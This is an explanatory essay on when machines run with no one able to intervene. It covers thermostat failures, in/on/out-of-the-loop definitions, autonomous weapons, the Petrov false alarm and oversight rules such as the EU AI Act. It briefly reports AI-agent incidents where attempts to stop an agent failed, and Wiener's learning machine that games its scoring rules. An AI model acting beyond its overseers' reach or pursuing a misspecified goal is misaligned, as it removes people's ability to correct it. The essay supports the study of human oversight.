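# Systems that run with no one able to intervene: from the thermostat to the AI agent

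## In, on and out of the loop, and the thermostat as the simplest case

A machine runs with no one able to intervene when, for some period, no person can both see what it does and correct it in time. The period may last milliseconds, as when trading programs react to one another on a stock exchange, or years, as when a land mine lies in a field. A household heating system runs this way every working day while the house is empty. If a fault occurs during the period, the machine keeps doing the wrong thing until it stops by itself, another device stops it, or a person finds out and gets to it. Most unattended machines never do serious harm, but a few have lost large sums of money or killed people.

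Engineers, soldiers, lawyers and safety researchers disagree about when it is acceptable to let a machine run with no one able to intervene. Some hold that a person must always be able to stop it. Others would let it run alone if fixed limits bound what it can do, and still others point to accidents in which human intervention caused the damage. They all talk about "loops", a vocabulary from control engineering that many writers now use loosely enough to cause confusion. The thermostat is a good place to learn these terms because it is a complete control loop with very few parts.

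### How a thermostat works and fails

A thermostat measures the temperature it regulates and acts on the measurement, which engineers call closed-loop control. TechTarget's dictionary entry *closed loop control system* contrasts it with a heater that runs for ten minutes every hour regardless of the temperature. That heater is an open-loop system because its controller receives no information about the room's temperature.

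In a mechanical thermostat, the sensor is a strip of two metals bonded together. *Thermostats*, a training text for construction crews, gives brass and invar as the pair. Invar, an alloy of iron and nickel, hardly expands when it warms. Brass expands much more, so the strip bends as the temperature rises. One end carries an electrical contact. When the room cools, the strip bends back until this contact touches a fixed one, which completes the circuit and starts the heater. When the room warms, the strip bends the other way and breaks the circuit. In some designs, a small magnet makes the contacts snap together and apart instead of moving slowly.

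The owner's dial fixes the set point, the temperature to hold, by shifting how far the strip has to bend before the contacts part. The heater does not switch on and off at exactly that temperature. There is a band around it, and the rule has three parts. With a set point S and a half-width b:

- at or below S − b, the heater goes on;
- at or above S + b, the heater goes off;
- in between, the heater stays as it was.

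With S at 20°C and b at half a degree, heating starts at 19.5°C and stops at 20.5°C. At 20°C the heater may be on (if the room is warming up) or off (if it is cooling down). Without the band, the heater would keep switching on and off around the set point. TechTarget warns that such short cycling can damage an air conditioner's compressor.

No one needs to act during this sequence. Once the owner has chosen the set point, the loop runs from strip to contact to heater to room air and back to the strip.

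If the contact sticks closed, the heater receives current whatever the temperature. The house warms past 20.5 degrees until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, or until a separate cut-out switch breaks the circuit. Carey, a contributor to an online forum for the heating trade, described a thermostat that stuck on while the owner was away. The furnace's limit switches all worked, but candles melted, wine bottles burst, and the heat and dryness damaged the woodwork. This is one person's forum account and isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but it fits the mechanism.

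If the contact sticks open, the heater never starts and the house drifts towards the outdoor temperature. Nobody notices in summer, but in a hard frost the pipes may freeze and burst.

Neither fault is noticeable at first. On a cold morning, a thermostat whose contact has just stuck closed behaves like a working one, because the heater should be on anyway. The difference appears only when the room warms past the upper edge of the band and the stuck thermostat fails to turn the heater off.

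### Where the person stands

The thermostat's loop has no human in it, whereas "human in the loop" originally described a loop that literally passed through a person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace this image to a drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors, who extended a loop of sensors and actuators to include an operator. The operator received information from the sensors and sent instructions to the actuators. Wilson and colleagues object that people now apply the phrase to almost any system that involves a person, including decision software that has no loop.

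The debate on autonomous weapons has produced tighter definitions. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, sorted machines by their relationship to a human controller:

- **In the loop:** the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for a person before it goes on. They also call this semi-autonomous.
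- **On the loop:** the machine goes on by itself while a person monitors it and can step in if it fails. They also call this human-supervised.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine goes on by itself and people are unable to intervene. They also call this fully autonomous.

A year later, Scharre (2016) expanded the last of these in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defining a system as out of the loop when the operator cannot observe its behaviour and correct it in sufficient time. The additions about observing and time are important. An operator may have a working off-switch but not know that anything is wrong, or may watch the whole failure on a screen with no way to stop it.

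*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test for telling whether a person is in the loop or on it. The person is in the loop if the machine would produce nothing without them, and on the loop at most if it would carry on. Even someone who signs off purely by routine is in the loop, as long as the machine waits for the sign-off. Whether that person knows enough to refuse is a separate question, and Scharre explicitly assumes an operator with enough information to make more than a pro forma choice.

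These distinctions have a precursor in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators and sensors at different degrees of automation. Its ten-level scale became the standard reference in the field, mostly as reworded by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. The right-hand column below translates the scale into Scharre and Horowitz's terms, though the fit is rough from level 7 on.

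| Level | What the computer does | Where that leaves the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | On the loop, if the time is long enough to use |
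| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Too late for this action, perhaps on the loop for the next |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop, unless the person asks in time |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

Baum and Laux argue that the scale's even steps hide its most important change, the switch in default between levels 5 and 6. If the operator doesn't respond, perhaps after fainting or losing the radio link, the machine stops at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

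In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman criticizes the scale as one-dimensional because it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends designs that score high on both. The thermostat offers modest support for this view, since adding a phone connection gives the owner more control without changing how much the thermostat does by itself.

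### Out of the loop for how long, and for which task

Scharre uses the thermostat as an example, writing that it operates fully autonomously while the owner is away and that the owner learns on coming home whether it did what it should have. In a footnote he adds that a web-enabled thermostat would be under human supervision while someone was watching it from a smartphone, provided that person could also change it remotely.

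Both conditions in that footnote matter. An app that displays the temperature but has no controls keeps the owner informed, as a colleague might be kept "in the loop" about a project. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this information loop from a control loop, where something has to travel back. And an app with full controls is no use while the phone lies face down in a meeting. Suppose the owner leaves at eight, looks at the app for a minute at eleven, and comes home at six. While away, the owner was on the loop for one minute and out of it for the rest of the time, though the thermostat itself did not change. Being out of the loop is therefore a fact about a period and a setting, and tells us little about the type of machine.

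A person's place in the loop can also vary by task within one machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could countermand. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on it for routes and out of it for emergency braking. Scharre and Horowitz similarly judge guided missiles by task. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft often cannot recall it, and a cruise missile may fly for hours beyond anyone's reach. Scharre and Horowitz still class such weapons as having a human in the loop, because the task they care about is selecting the target, and a person did that before launch. The human is out of the loop for steering from the moment of firing.

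Baum and Laux use "on the loop" more broadly than Scharre does. They include someone who reads the logs once a week and adjusts the system afterwards (asynchronous control) and someone who sets in advance what the system may do (anticipatory control). The absent homeowner, who chose the set point and can change it tonight, is on the loop in the anticipatory sense. But Baum and Laux grant that only a person watching at the time can alter a decision under way. Scharre's narrower usage is more useful for asking what happens to the house between eight and six.

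### The time to correction

Scharre treats the delay between the start of a failure and the operator's corrective action as a key element of risk. This is the time to correction, and it runs until the correction has taken effect. It has four parts:

time to correction = noticing + understanding + acting + taking effect

Suppose the thermostat's contact sticks closed at nine in the morning, an hour after the owner has left. Without a phone connection, she doesn't notice until she walks into a very hot house at six, nine hours later. Understanding the fault takes a few minutes. She turns the dial right down, the heater keeps running, and she concludes that the dial no longer controls it. She then acts by walking to the furnace and switching it off. The burner stops at once, but the full effect takes longer because the rooms stay hot for some time. Almost all of the delay comes from noticing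 the fault.

In a second version of the case, she has a connected thermostat that sends a warning at 26 degrees. The warning arrives at eleven and she reads it at twenty to twelve. She thinks it might be the sun on the sensor, so she lowers the set point from her desk and waits. By noon the temperature is still climbing, and she realizes the furnace isn't responding. Her phone can only send instructions to the thermostat, whose contact has stuck, so she can't turn the furnace off until a neighbour with a key gets to it at half past twelve. The connection has cut the delay from nine hours to three and a half. It would have put her on the loop if somebody had entered the wrong set point, but it didn't with a welded contact, because her only remote control ran through the broken part.

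The four terms can also fail separately in other systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 AI-agent incidents. In 60 of them, people had no chance to intervene in time, and in another 42, someone recognised the problem but the attempt to stop it or hand it over failed.

Whether a given delay is short enough depends on the time to harm, meaning the time from the start of the fault until serious damage if nothing intervenes. In Scharre's example of a self-driving car, the steering wheel is a real safeguard at walking pace with an attentive person in the seat, but "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic with the person looking elsewhere. He still classes the fast car as supervised operation with a high potential for damage. Under his own definition, it seems cleaner to say that the car is out of the loop for the seconds in which the person could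 not intervene in time, even though it has a steering wheel.

Supervision is useful even when a system acts too fast for people to stop a single mistake, because many failures repeat. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with automated defences against rockets and missiles, such as the American ship-based Aegis. These systems select and fire at incoming objects while a crew watches. The crew may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, but it can still shut the system down before the next one. Because the crew sits beside the hardware, it can do this physically if the software no longer responds.

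### Damage potential

Scharre combines the delay with the hazard of the task in a quantity he calls damage potential: the damage that a system could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. His account is verbal, but it goes easily into symbols. Let h(t) be the rate at which the failing system does harm, t hours after the fault begins. Let C be the time to correction and E the time at which the system stops by itself, because it has finished the task or run out of means. Then

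damage potential = ∫ h(t) dt, from t = 0 to the earlier of C and E.

The rate h depends on the task and the place. The same software fault in a car can have very different results on a closed track and in a crowded street. For the stuck thermostat, h is close to zero for the first hours, while the house is merely too warm, and rises once things begin to melt or crack. This is why a delay of nine hours, which would be absurd for a car, may only waste fuel in a house. The damage also depends on the end point E. Scharre's extreme case is a weapon that keeps engaging the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, so he counts magazine size and geographic reach among the things that determine damage potential. A bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance can do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. Similarly, a heater with a stuck contact stops when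 its oil tank is empty, but one on mains gas can keep burning until someone comes.

Damage potential covers only the consequences of a failure. Risk also includes the probability of failure, so people may reasonably accept a machine with high damage potential if it is reliable enough. Scharre points out that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in all identical ones, so a military should add up the damage potential of all the units operating at the same time. The same would apply to a fleet of connected thermostats.

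Putting a person in or on the loop shortens C. The person can limit how far a failure goes but cannot always prevent one. Scharre concedes that the operator of a supervised or even a semi-autonomous system may learn of a failure only after it has happened.

### Control beforehand and control afterwards

By control, Scharre means both the ability to correct a system and the earlier ability to predict how it will behave in the environment where it will run, including when it will fail. Accurate predictions let the operator use the system only where it works, but they matter less when the operator can correct it effectively.

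An owner who locks the front door gives up the second ability until evening and relies entirely on the first. She can reasonably do this without much thought, because she knows what the thermostat does, has watched it work for years, and could list most of the ways it might go wrong. When no one can correct a machine for a period, all the care that would have gone into correcting it has to go into deciding beforehand whether to leave it running.

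Scharre and Horowitz distinguish the relationship between human and machine from the machine's complexity and the task it performs. People often confuse the first two. A toaster and a land mine are both simple mechanical switches with nobody in the loop once someone has set them, but their tasks differ, so one can burn a slice of bread and the other can kill someone. A complex machine can still leave the decision to a human. A fighter pilot who engages an aircraft beyond visual range relies on radar and computers to find and identify a target he never sees, but he still has to fire the missile. CNAS (2015) told diplomats at a United Nations meeting on weapons in April that a very intelligent system can have a person in the loop or on it.

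Everyday terms for thermostats reflect how complex they are, regardless of whether anyone supervises them. Scharre and Horowitz observe that people tend to call a mechanical thermostat "automatic" and a programmable one "automated", and sometimes reserve "autonomous" for a learning thermostat such as the Nest, which adapts its behaviour. If the house is empty and no one can adjust the thermostat by phone, humans are out of the loop in all three cases.

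Complexity matters because it makes a system harder to predict. A bimetal strip only opens or closes a contact, so its owner can quickly think through both ways it can fail. A learning thermostat handles more situations sensibly, but its owner knows less exactly what it will have done by six o'clock. Complex systems may behave well under nearly all conditions, and Scharre does not conclude that they are inherently unpredictable. But nobody can check them under every condition, so a person who leaves one running is less sure where the safe conditions end.

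## The view that a person must always be able to stop the machine

People who want to keep machines under human control often ask for a stop button. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why a button is not enough. Wiener (1960) argued in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that human action is itself feedback. A person supervising a machine forms a closed loop, much as a thermostat does, because she observes what the machine is doing, compares it with what she wants, acts, and observes again. If her observations arrive too late, her power to act is useless.

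Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. A supervisor with a working switch but no timely information about the machine has the same problem.

Wiener expected the speed of machines to leave even healthy, attentive supervisors unable to intervene in time. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism after that point cannot prevent anything. The supervisor may still have a way to stop the machine, just as a driver who sees a wall too late still has a working brake. To prevent disasters, Wiener wrote, people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with what the machines can do.

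Wiener gave two examples in which correction is delayed for different reasons. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and it has nearly drowned him by the time the master returns. The boy notices the fault at once but does not know the spell that stops the broom. Wiener noted that if the boy had to search his master's library for it, he might drown before he found it. In the second example, the owner of an automated bottle factory programs it for maximum output. He could halt it on any day, but he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier only when the unsaleable stock has bankrupted him. The factory is not meaningfully faster than its owner. Wiener held that the difficulty arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

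Wiener concludes that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the purpose they want. His example is a learning machine that a military trains on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the game's scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

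Wiener's condition is weaker than the rule that a person must always be able to stop the machine, because it allows a machine that no one can stop if we are sure beforehand that its purpose is the one we want. To reach the strict rule, one has to add that nobody can be sure enough when the possible harm is great. Most of the later argument is about that premise.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener's best evidence that machines could escape their makers' fully effective control came from checkers. He reported that learning programs could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known program of this kind, replied in *Science* in September 1960. His central claim, as extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from an occasional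 malfunction, puts out nothing that somebody has not put in. He added that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel kept to this position for decades. In comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that the later Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears were largely unjustified. But he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines are those of our own stupidity in material form. Wiener never entirely abandoned that view. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who don't realise what machines can and cannot do.

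Samuel's denial that machines have a will still holds, and it is useful because it lets people discuss unattended machines without supposing that the machines want anything, and it leaves responsibility for the outcome with whoever built them and set them going. But Wiener's two examples do not depend on machines having a will. The broom carries water because the boy told it to, and the factory makes bottles because its owner asked for bottles. A machine that does exactly what it was told can still ruin the person who instructed it, if the instruction was wrong and he finds out too late.

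Samuel's exception for malfunctions also matters more than it seems to. A welded thermostat contact is an infrequent malfunction, but its consequences depend on what the heater can do before someone reaches it. His claim that a machine follows rules the programmer specified has held up less well. In an April 2026 policy paper, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington) points out that developers train modern machine-learning systems on data, and the systems' decision rules emerge from that training. Samuel could reply that people still chose the data and the objective. That would settle who is responsible, but it wouldn't help a supervisor see in time what the system is about to do.

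### Limiting the damage after the first failure

Scharre argues that human supervision is useful even if, as Wiener argued, the person is usually too slow to stop the machine in time. Someone who misses the first failure can still prevent later ones, and so acts as a fail-safe that limits the total number of failures.

He illustrates the point with four weapons that attack radar stations, imagining that all four share the same sensor and targeting software. Two of them exist. The HARM is an American missile that a pilot launches at a known or likely radar and that then homes in by itself. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over a wide area, looks for a radar and dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends each target it finds to a human controller and waits for approval, while the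 other attacks without approval.

| Weapon | Who chooses the particular target | Time in the air | Wrong targets that can follow from one human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The person who launches it | About four and a half minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon, within an area a person chose | More than two and a half hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | The controller, one target at a time | Hours, but each missile flies only briefly | One |
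| Drone that does not ask | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Suppose the shared software begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM endangers a friendly radar only if the radar lies within the seeker's narrow field during the short time the seeker is active. After one bad hit, the crew stops firing. The Harpy also carries only one warhead, but it has far more time and space in which to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall any Harpies already in the air.

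An example with invented numbers shows how flight time and magazine size together affect the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose a faulty weapon would attack certain friendly radars, and comes across one at random, on average once in every five hours of searching. The chance of at least one such encounter in T hours is 1 − e^(−T/5), which is about 1.5 per cent for a flight of four and a half minutes and about 39 per cent for one of two and a half hours. On average, a drone that carries four missiles, searches for 24 hours and never asks for approval would come across nearly five such radars and fire about three and a half of its missiles at them. The true gap between the HARM and the Harpy is probably wider than these figures suggest, since the HARM hardly searches at all.

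The drone that asks for approval would find just as many friendly radars. Its controller might well approve the first strike, particularly if the picture on the screen is poor. But once the mistake is discovered, the controller can stop the drone from firing its remaining missiles by refusing every later request.

The person who fires a HARM can consider whether a particular radar stands in a city, while the person who launches a Harpy can only judge whether it is acceptable to attack radars somewhere in a region. A drone can come home, so a commander might send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If the drone can attack without approval, the commander has handed over the decision to attack a target and possibly also the decision to start a war. Scharre thinks such a patrol is plausible, because commanders might prefer a crewless aircraft for dangerous areas and want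 it to be able to defend itself if the enemy jams its radio.

A fault does more harm when many weapons share it. If a hundred Harpies with the fault described above were all in the air, about 39 would strike friendly radars, on the same invented figures. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one flaw disables or misdirects many units at once. Scharre contrasts it with human error, since people differ and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This advantage of human decisions weakens when the people all rely on one display. Crews were supervising the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

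The comparison gives both kinds of weapon the same fault, so it shows that weapons which choose their own targets have a larger worst case, but not whether they would do more harm on average. Scharre grants that such a weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one. His case depends on the judgement that a small chance of a mass failure can be worse than frequent small errors, which is easier to accept for weapons than for warehouse robots.

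He thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings, and he counts quicker reaction to an attack among their advantages. That leaves room for narrow defensive systems such as Aegis.

### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known story in favour of keeping a person in the loop is that of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass a warning up the chain of command, and Soviet leaders would have had perhaps half an hour from launch to decide on a response. He instead told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

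He later gave several reasons. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real American attack, so five made no sense to him. He did not trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He admitted that he had not been certain and put the odds at about even. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight, which high clouds had reflected towards a satellite at an unlucky angle.

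The episode shows that a person can catch a machine's error even when the machine reports high confidence. Petrov could do so because he had information that did not come from the faulty satellites, understood what a real attack would look like, and had several minutes to think. In Wiener's terms, his feedback loop was intact. An officer with only the satellite display and ten seconds could not have done the same, however brave he was. The case also shows the value of a safe default. The satellites were not wired to the missiles, so the alarm would not have launched anything if Petrov had fainted.

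The Petrov case does not prove that he prevented a nuclear war. Other officers stood between him and the Soviet leadership, and any of them might have doubted the alarm. Within minutes, they would also have seen that ground radars still showed no missiles. A single case also cannot show how often people in his position would judge correctly. Petrov thought that some of his colleagues, who had a purely military education, would have reported an attack.

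In the same month, on 1 September 1983, Soviet commanders on the ground ordered a fighter pilot to shoot down an intruding aircraft, and he did. It was a Korean airliner, and all 269 people on board died. People were in the loop at every step, but they misidentified the aircraft. Together, the two cases support the claim that human judgement can stop a machine's error, but they do not show how often it will.

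### From an argument to rules

The idea entered diplomacy as "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British campaign group, put forward in 2013. It appealed to many governments because it excludes an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but it has been hard to define. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three elements in a 2015 primer: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful; and they are properly trained to use a weapon that has been designed and tested for effective control.

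In his paper on operational risk, Scharre deliberately leaves the word "meaningful" aside and asks only what makes control effective. This distinction helps to sort the arguments for human control. One argument concerns safety, and evidence about accidents could strengthen or weaken it. Another is the moral argument that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if autonomous weapons turn out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

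*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. It included weapons that have a human supervisor if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. This is close to Wiener's point that a person cannot control a machine without timely information.

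In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit only two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others it recommended human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation, along with limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. These limits would restrict what a weapon could do if nobody stopped it.

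Diplomats have discussed such rules in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. A group of government experts is working on elements of a possible agreement under a mandate that runs out in 2026. It scheduled two sessions for that year, one in March and one from late August to early September, and the treaty's members are due to consider its work at a review conference in November. Drafts from 2025 use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is looser than the campaigners wanted. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Some states have therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that provided for further consultations. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority but cannot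 oblige a state to join a treaty.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did. The policy dates from 2012, and the version revised in January 2023 says designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level may vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that will then pick its own targets. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks do not need this review, provided they fire at objects, not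 people.

So the directive allows weapons that run with humans out of the loop, and regulates who has to approve them. Its wording remains in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and recommends an update.

Pressure on the policy now comes mainly from people who want more autonomy sooner. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Despite the headline, the command is still a concept, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its target date is 1 October 2027, and the president would have to establish it. But the memorandum behind it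 has already put one small Pentagon office in charge of coordinating investment in autonomous systems.

In civilian law, the nearest equivalent to the strict view is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a state it can hold without causing harm. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must in most cases confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

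This covers both halves of Wiener's requirement, the information and the means to act, which few rules on weapons do. But it sets no limit on how long correction may take. A supplier could provide clear displays and a working button for a system that does its harm before a person can read the display. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so regulators may read a time limit into them, but suppliers cannot yet know whether they will.

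The duties do not apply yet, either. Lawmakers originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

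### When no link to a person is possible

The rule that a person must always be able to stop the machine is more defensible if it means that someone must be able to stop the machine before it does serious harm. Taken literally, the rule would forbid anyone with a mechanical thermostat to go to work and leave the heating on, even though someone could usually turn it off before it did serious harm. The more defensible version would usually allow this, but not Scharre's self-driving car at highway speed, which could do serious harm before anyone could stop it.

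Even this version runs into tasks for which no link exists. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle is largely on its own. A spacecraft usually completes its descent to the surface of Mars before the first signal from that descent reaches Earth. In war, an enemy will try to jam or destroy the link. Refusing autonomy in these cases means giving up the task. ARI, which wants stricter rules, still calls lost communications the strongest operational case for removing the person, since a weapon that depends on a link goes inert when it loses it. (What a weapon ought to do at that moment is a separate design question.)

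ARI draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the places where a machine must work alone are also those where nobody can stop an error and where the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is highest. ARI is right that these machines have no fail-safe, but how much that matters depends on the damage they can do. The Mars lander can wreck only itself, so its engineers can reasonably accept the risk. An armed drone over a disputed border also has no one to correct it, but its failure could kill people who never agreed to take part.

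Those who hold the strict view can answer the objection by questioning whether the link is really gone. Scharre notes that a drone asking for approval needs to send only target data and perhaps a picture, which takes relatively little bandwidth, and that the controller could sit in a nearby aircraft within short radio range. A jammer that can block a video link to another continent may not block this shorter link, which carries less data. They can also have a person make the decision earlier, as the crew of a cruise missile does, though this works only against targets that someone has already found and that will not move.

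People who hold this view can also accept the loss of what such systems provide. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong 2004) describes how the American critic Lewis Mumford proposed cutting technological systems back until they permit human intervention. His favourite example was the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on steering his capsule by hand when its automatic control began to fail. The example supports his proposal less than he supposed, because Glenn was in the capsule, and the hard cases are those where nobody can be on board.

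Accepting the loss is a consistent position, and for some tasks the loss is small. An air force that refuses to use the Harpy can still use a HARM to attack radars it has located. For other tasks, people would die. If a ship's crew had to approve every shot at a salvo of incoming missiles, some of the missiles would probably get through. Almost nobody in the policy debate is willing to accept that. ARI wants the US Congress to guarantee a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, because an operator without a few seconds to think would simply approve whatever the machine proposes. Yet it would exclude time-critical defensive systems from the rule and let commanders obtain waivers. Five seconds is also too short for most operators to find out anything the screen does not already show them, so by Wiener's standard the window is necessary for control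 but does not guarantee it.

The exception for defence weakens the strict view more than its supporters usually admit. The crew of a ship's defensive gun may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot, so the gun is tolerable largely because it reaches only a few kilometres, fires only at things that fly towards the ship as a missile would, and runs automatically only when the crew expects an attack.

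## The view that a machine may run alone inside fixed limits

Engineers who design boilers, chemical plants and nuclear reactors apply the reasoning behind the ship's gun to machines in general. They assume that nobody will be able to step in for long periods, and they work out how much harm the machine could do before someone does. In their view, a machine may run alone if harm builds up slowly enough for help to arrive in time, or if something other than a person limits it.

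They attach conditions to this permission, which come down to five:

- The time to harm is longer than the time to correction. If it is shorter, the person arrives to find the damage already done.
- An independent limit stops the system at a fixed bound. It must share no part with the controller, because the controller may be the thing that has failed.
- The system can enter a safe state and hold it unaided. A limit may trip at nine in the morning when nobody will come until six, so whatever the machine does after the trip has to be harmless for nine hours.
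- Conditions stay within those in which somebody has tested the system. Engineers calculate the times and set the limits for particular weather, loads and faults, and their figures may mean little outside that range.
- People can undo the damage. Any of these estimates may be wrong, and an owner can replace a ruined carpet and adjust the estimate, but nobody can do the same for a death.

An independent limit is less necessary when harm develops slowly, and a good limit makes a fast fault tolerable. An owner who comes home long before the pipes freeze, for example, can do without a limit. In the formula for damage potential, a limit makes the system stop by itself sooner, so it matters much less when a person arrives.

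### A cold house and a hot tank

Take a house that loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. It is 20°C indoors and −10°C outdoors, so the heating has to supply 6 kilowatts to keep the temperature steady. The house has a time constant of 40 hours, which means that after any change in the heating, the gap between the present temperature and the one where the house will finally settle shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in 40 hours. With S for the starting temperature and F for the final one, the temperature after t hours is

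T = F + (S − F) × e^(−t/40).

If the heating sticks off, the house cools toward the outdoor temperature, so F is −10. It reaches freezing point when 30 × e^(−t/40) has fallen to 10, after 40 × ln 3, or about 44 hours.

If a 10-kilowatt furnace sticks on, the house warms toward the temperature at which it loses heat at 10 kilowatts, which is 50 degrees above the outdoor air. F is therefore 40°C, and the house reaches 35°C after 40 × ln 4, or about 55 hours.

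If the 3-kilowatt electric heater in a 150-litre hot-water tank in the same house sticks on when the water is at 60°C, the water reaches boiling point in about 2.3 hours. Warming it by one degree takes about 0.17 kilowatt-hours, so the 40-degree rise takes about 7 kilowatt-hours. A well-insulated tank loses too little heat in that time to change the result much.

| Fault | Harm begins at | Time to harm | After nine hours alone |
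|---|---|---|---|
| House, heating stuck off | 0°C | about 44 hours | 14°C |
| House, 10 kW furnace stuck on | 35°C | about 55 hours | 24°C |
| Tank, 3 kW heater stuck on | 100°C | about 2.3 hours | Past boiling point for more than six hours |

An owner who is out from nine to six comes back to a chilly or stuffy house, but she has lost only fuel. Nine hours is far too long to leave the tank, even though its heater is less than a third as powerful as the furnace, because the house needs 8 kilowatt-hours to warm by a degree, roughly 46 times as much as the tank.

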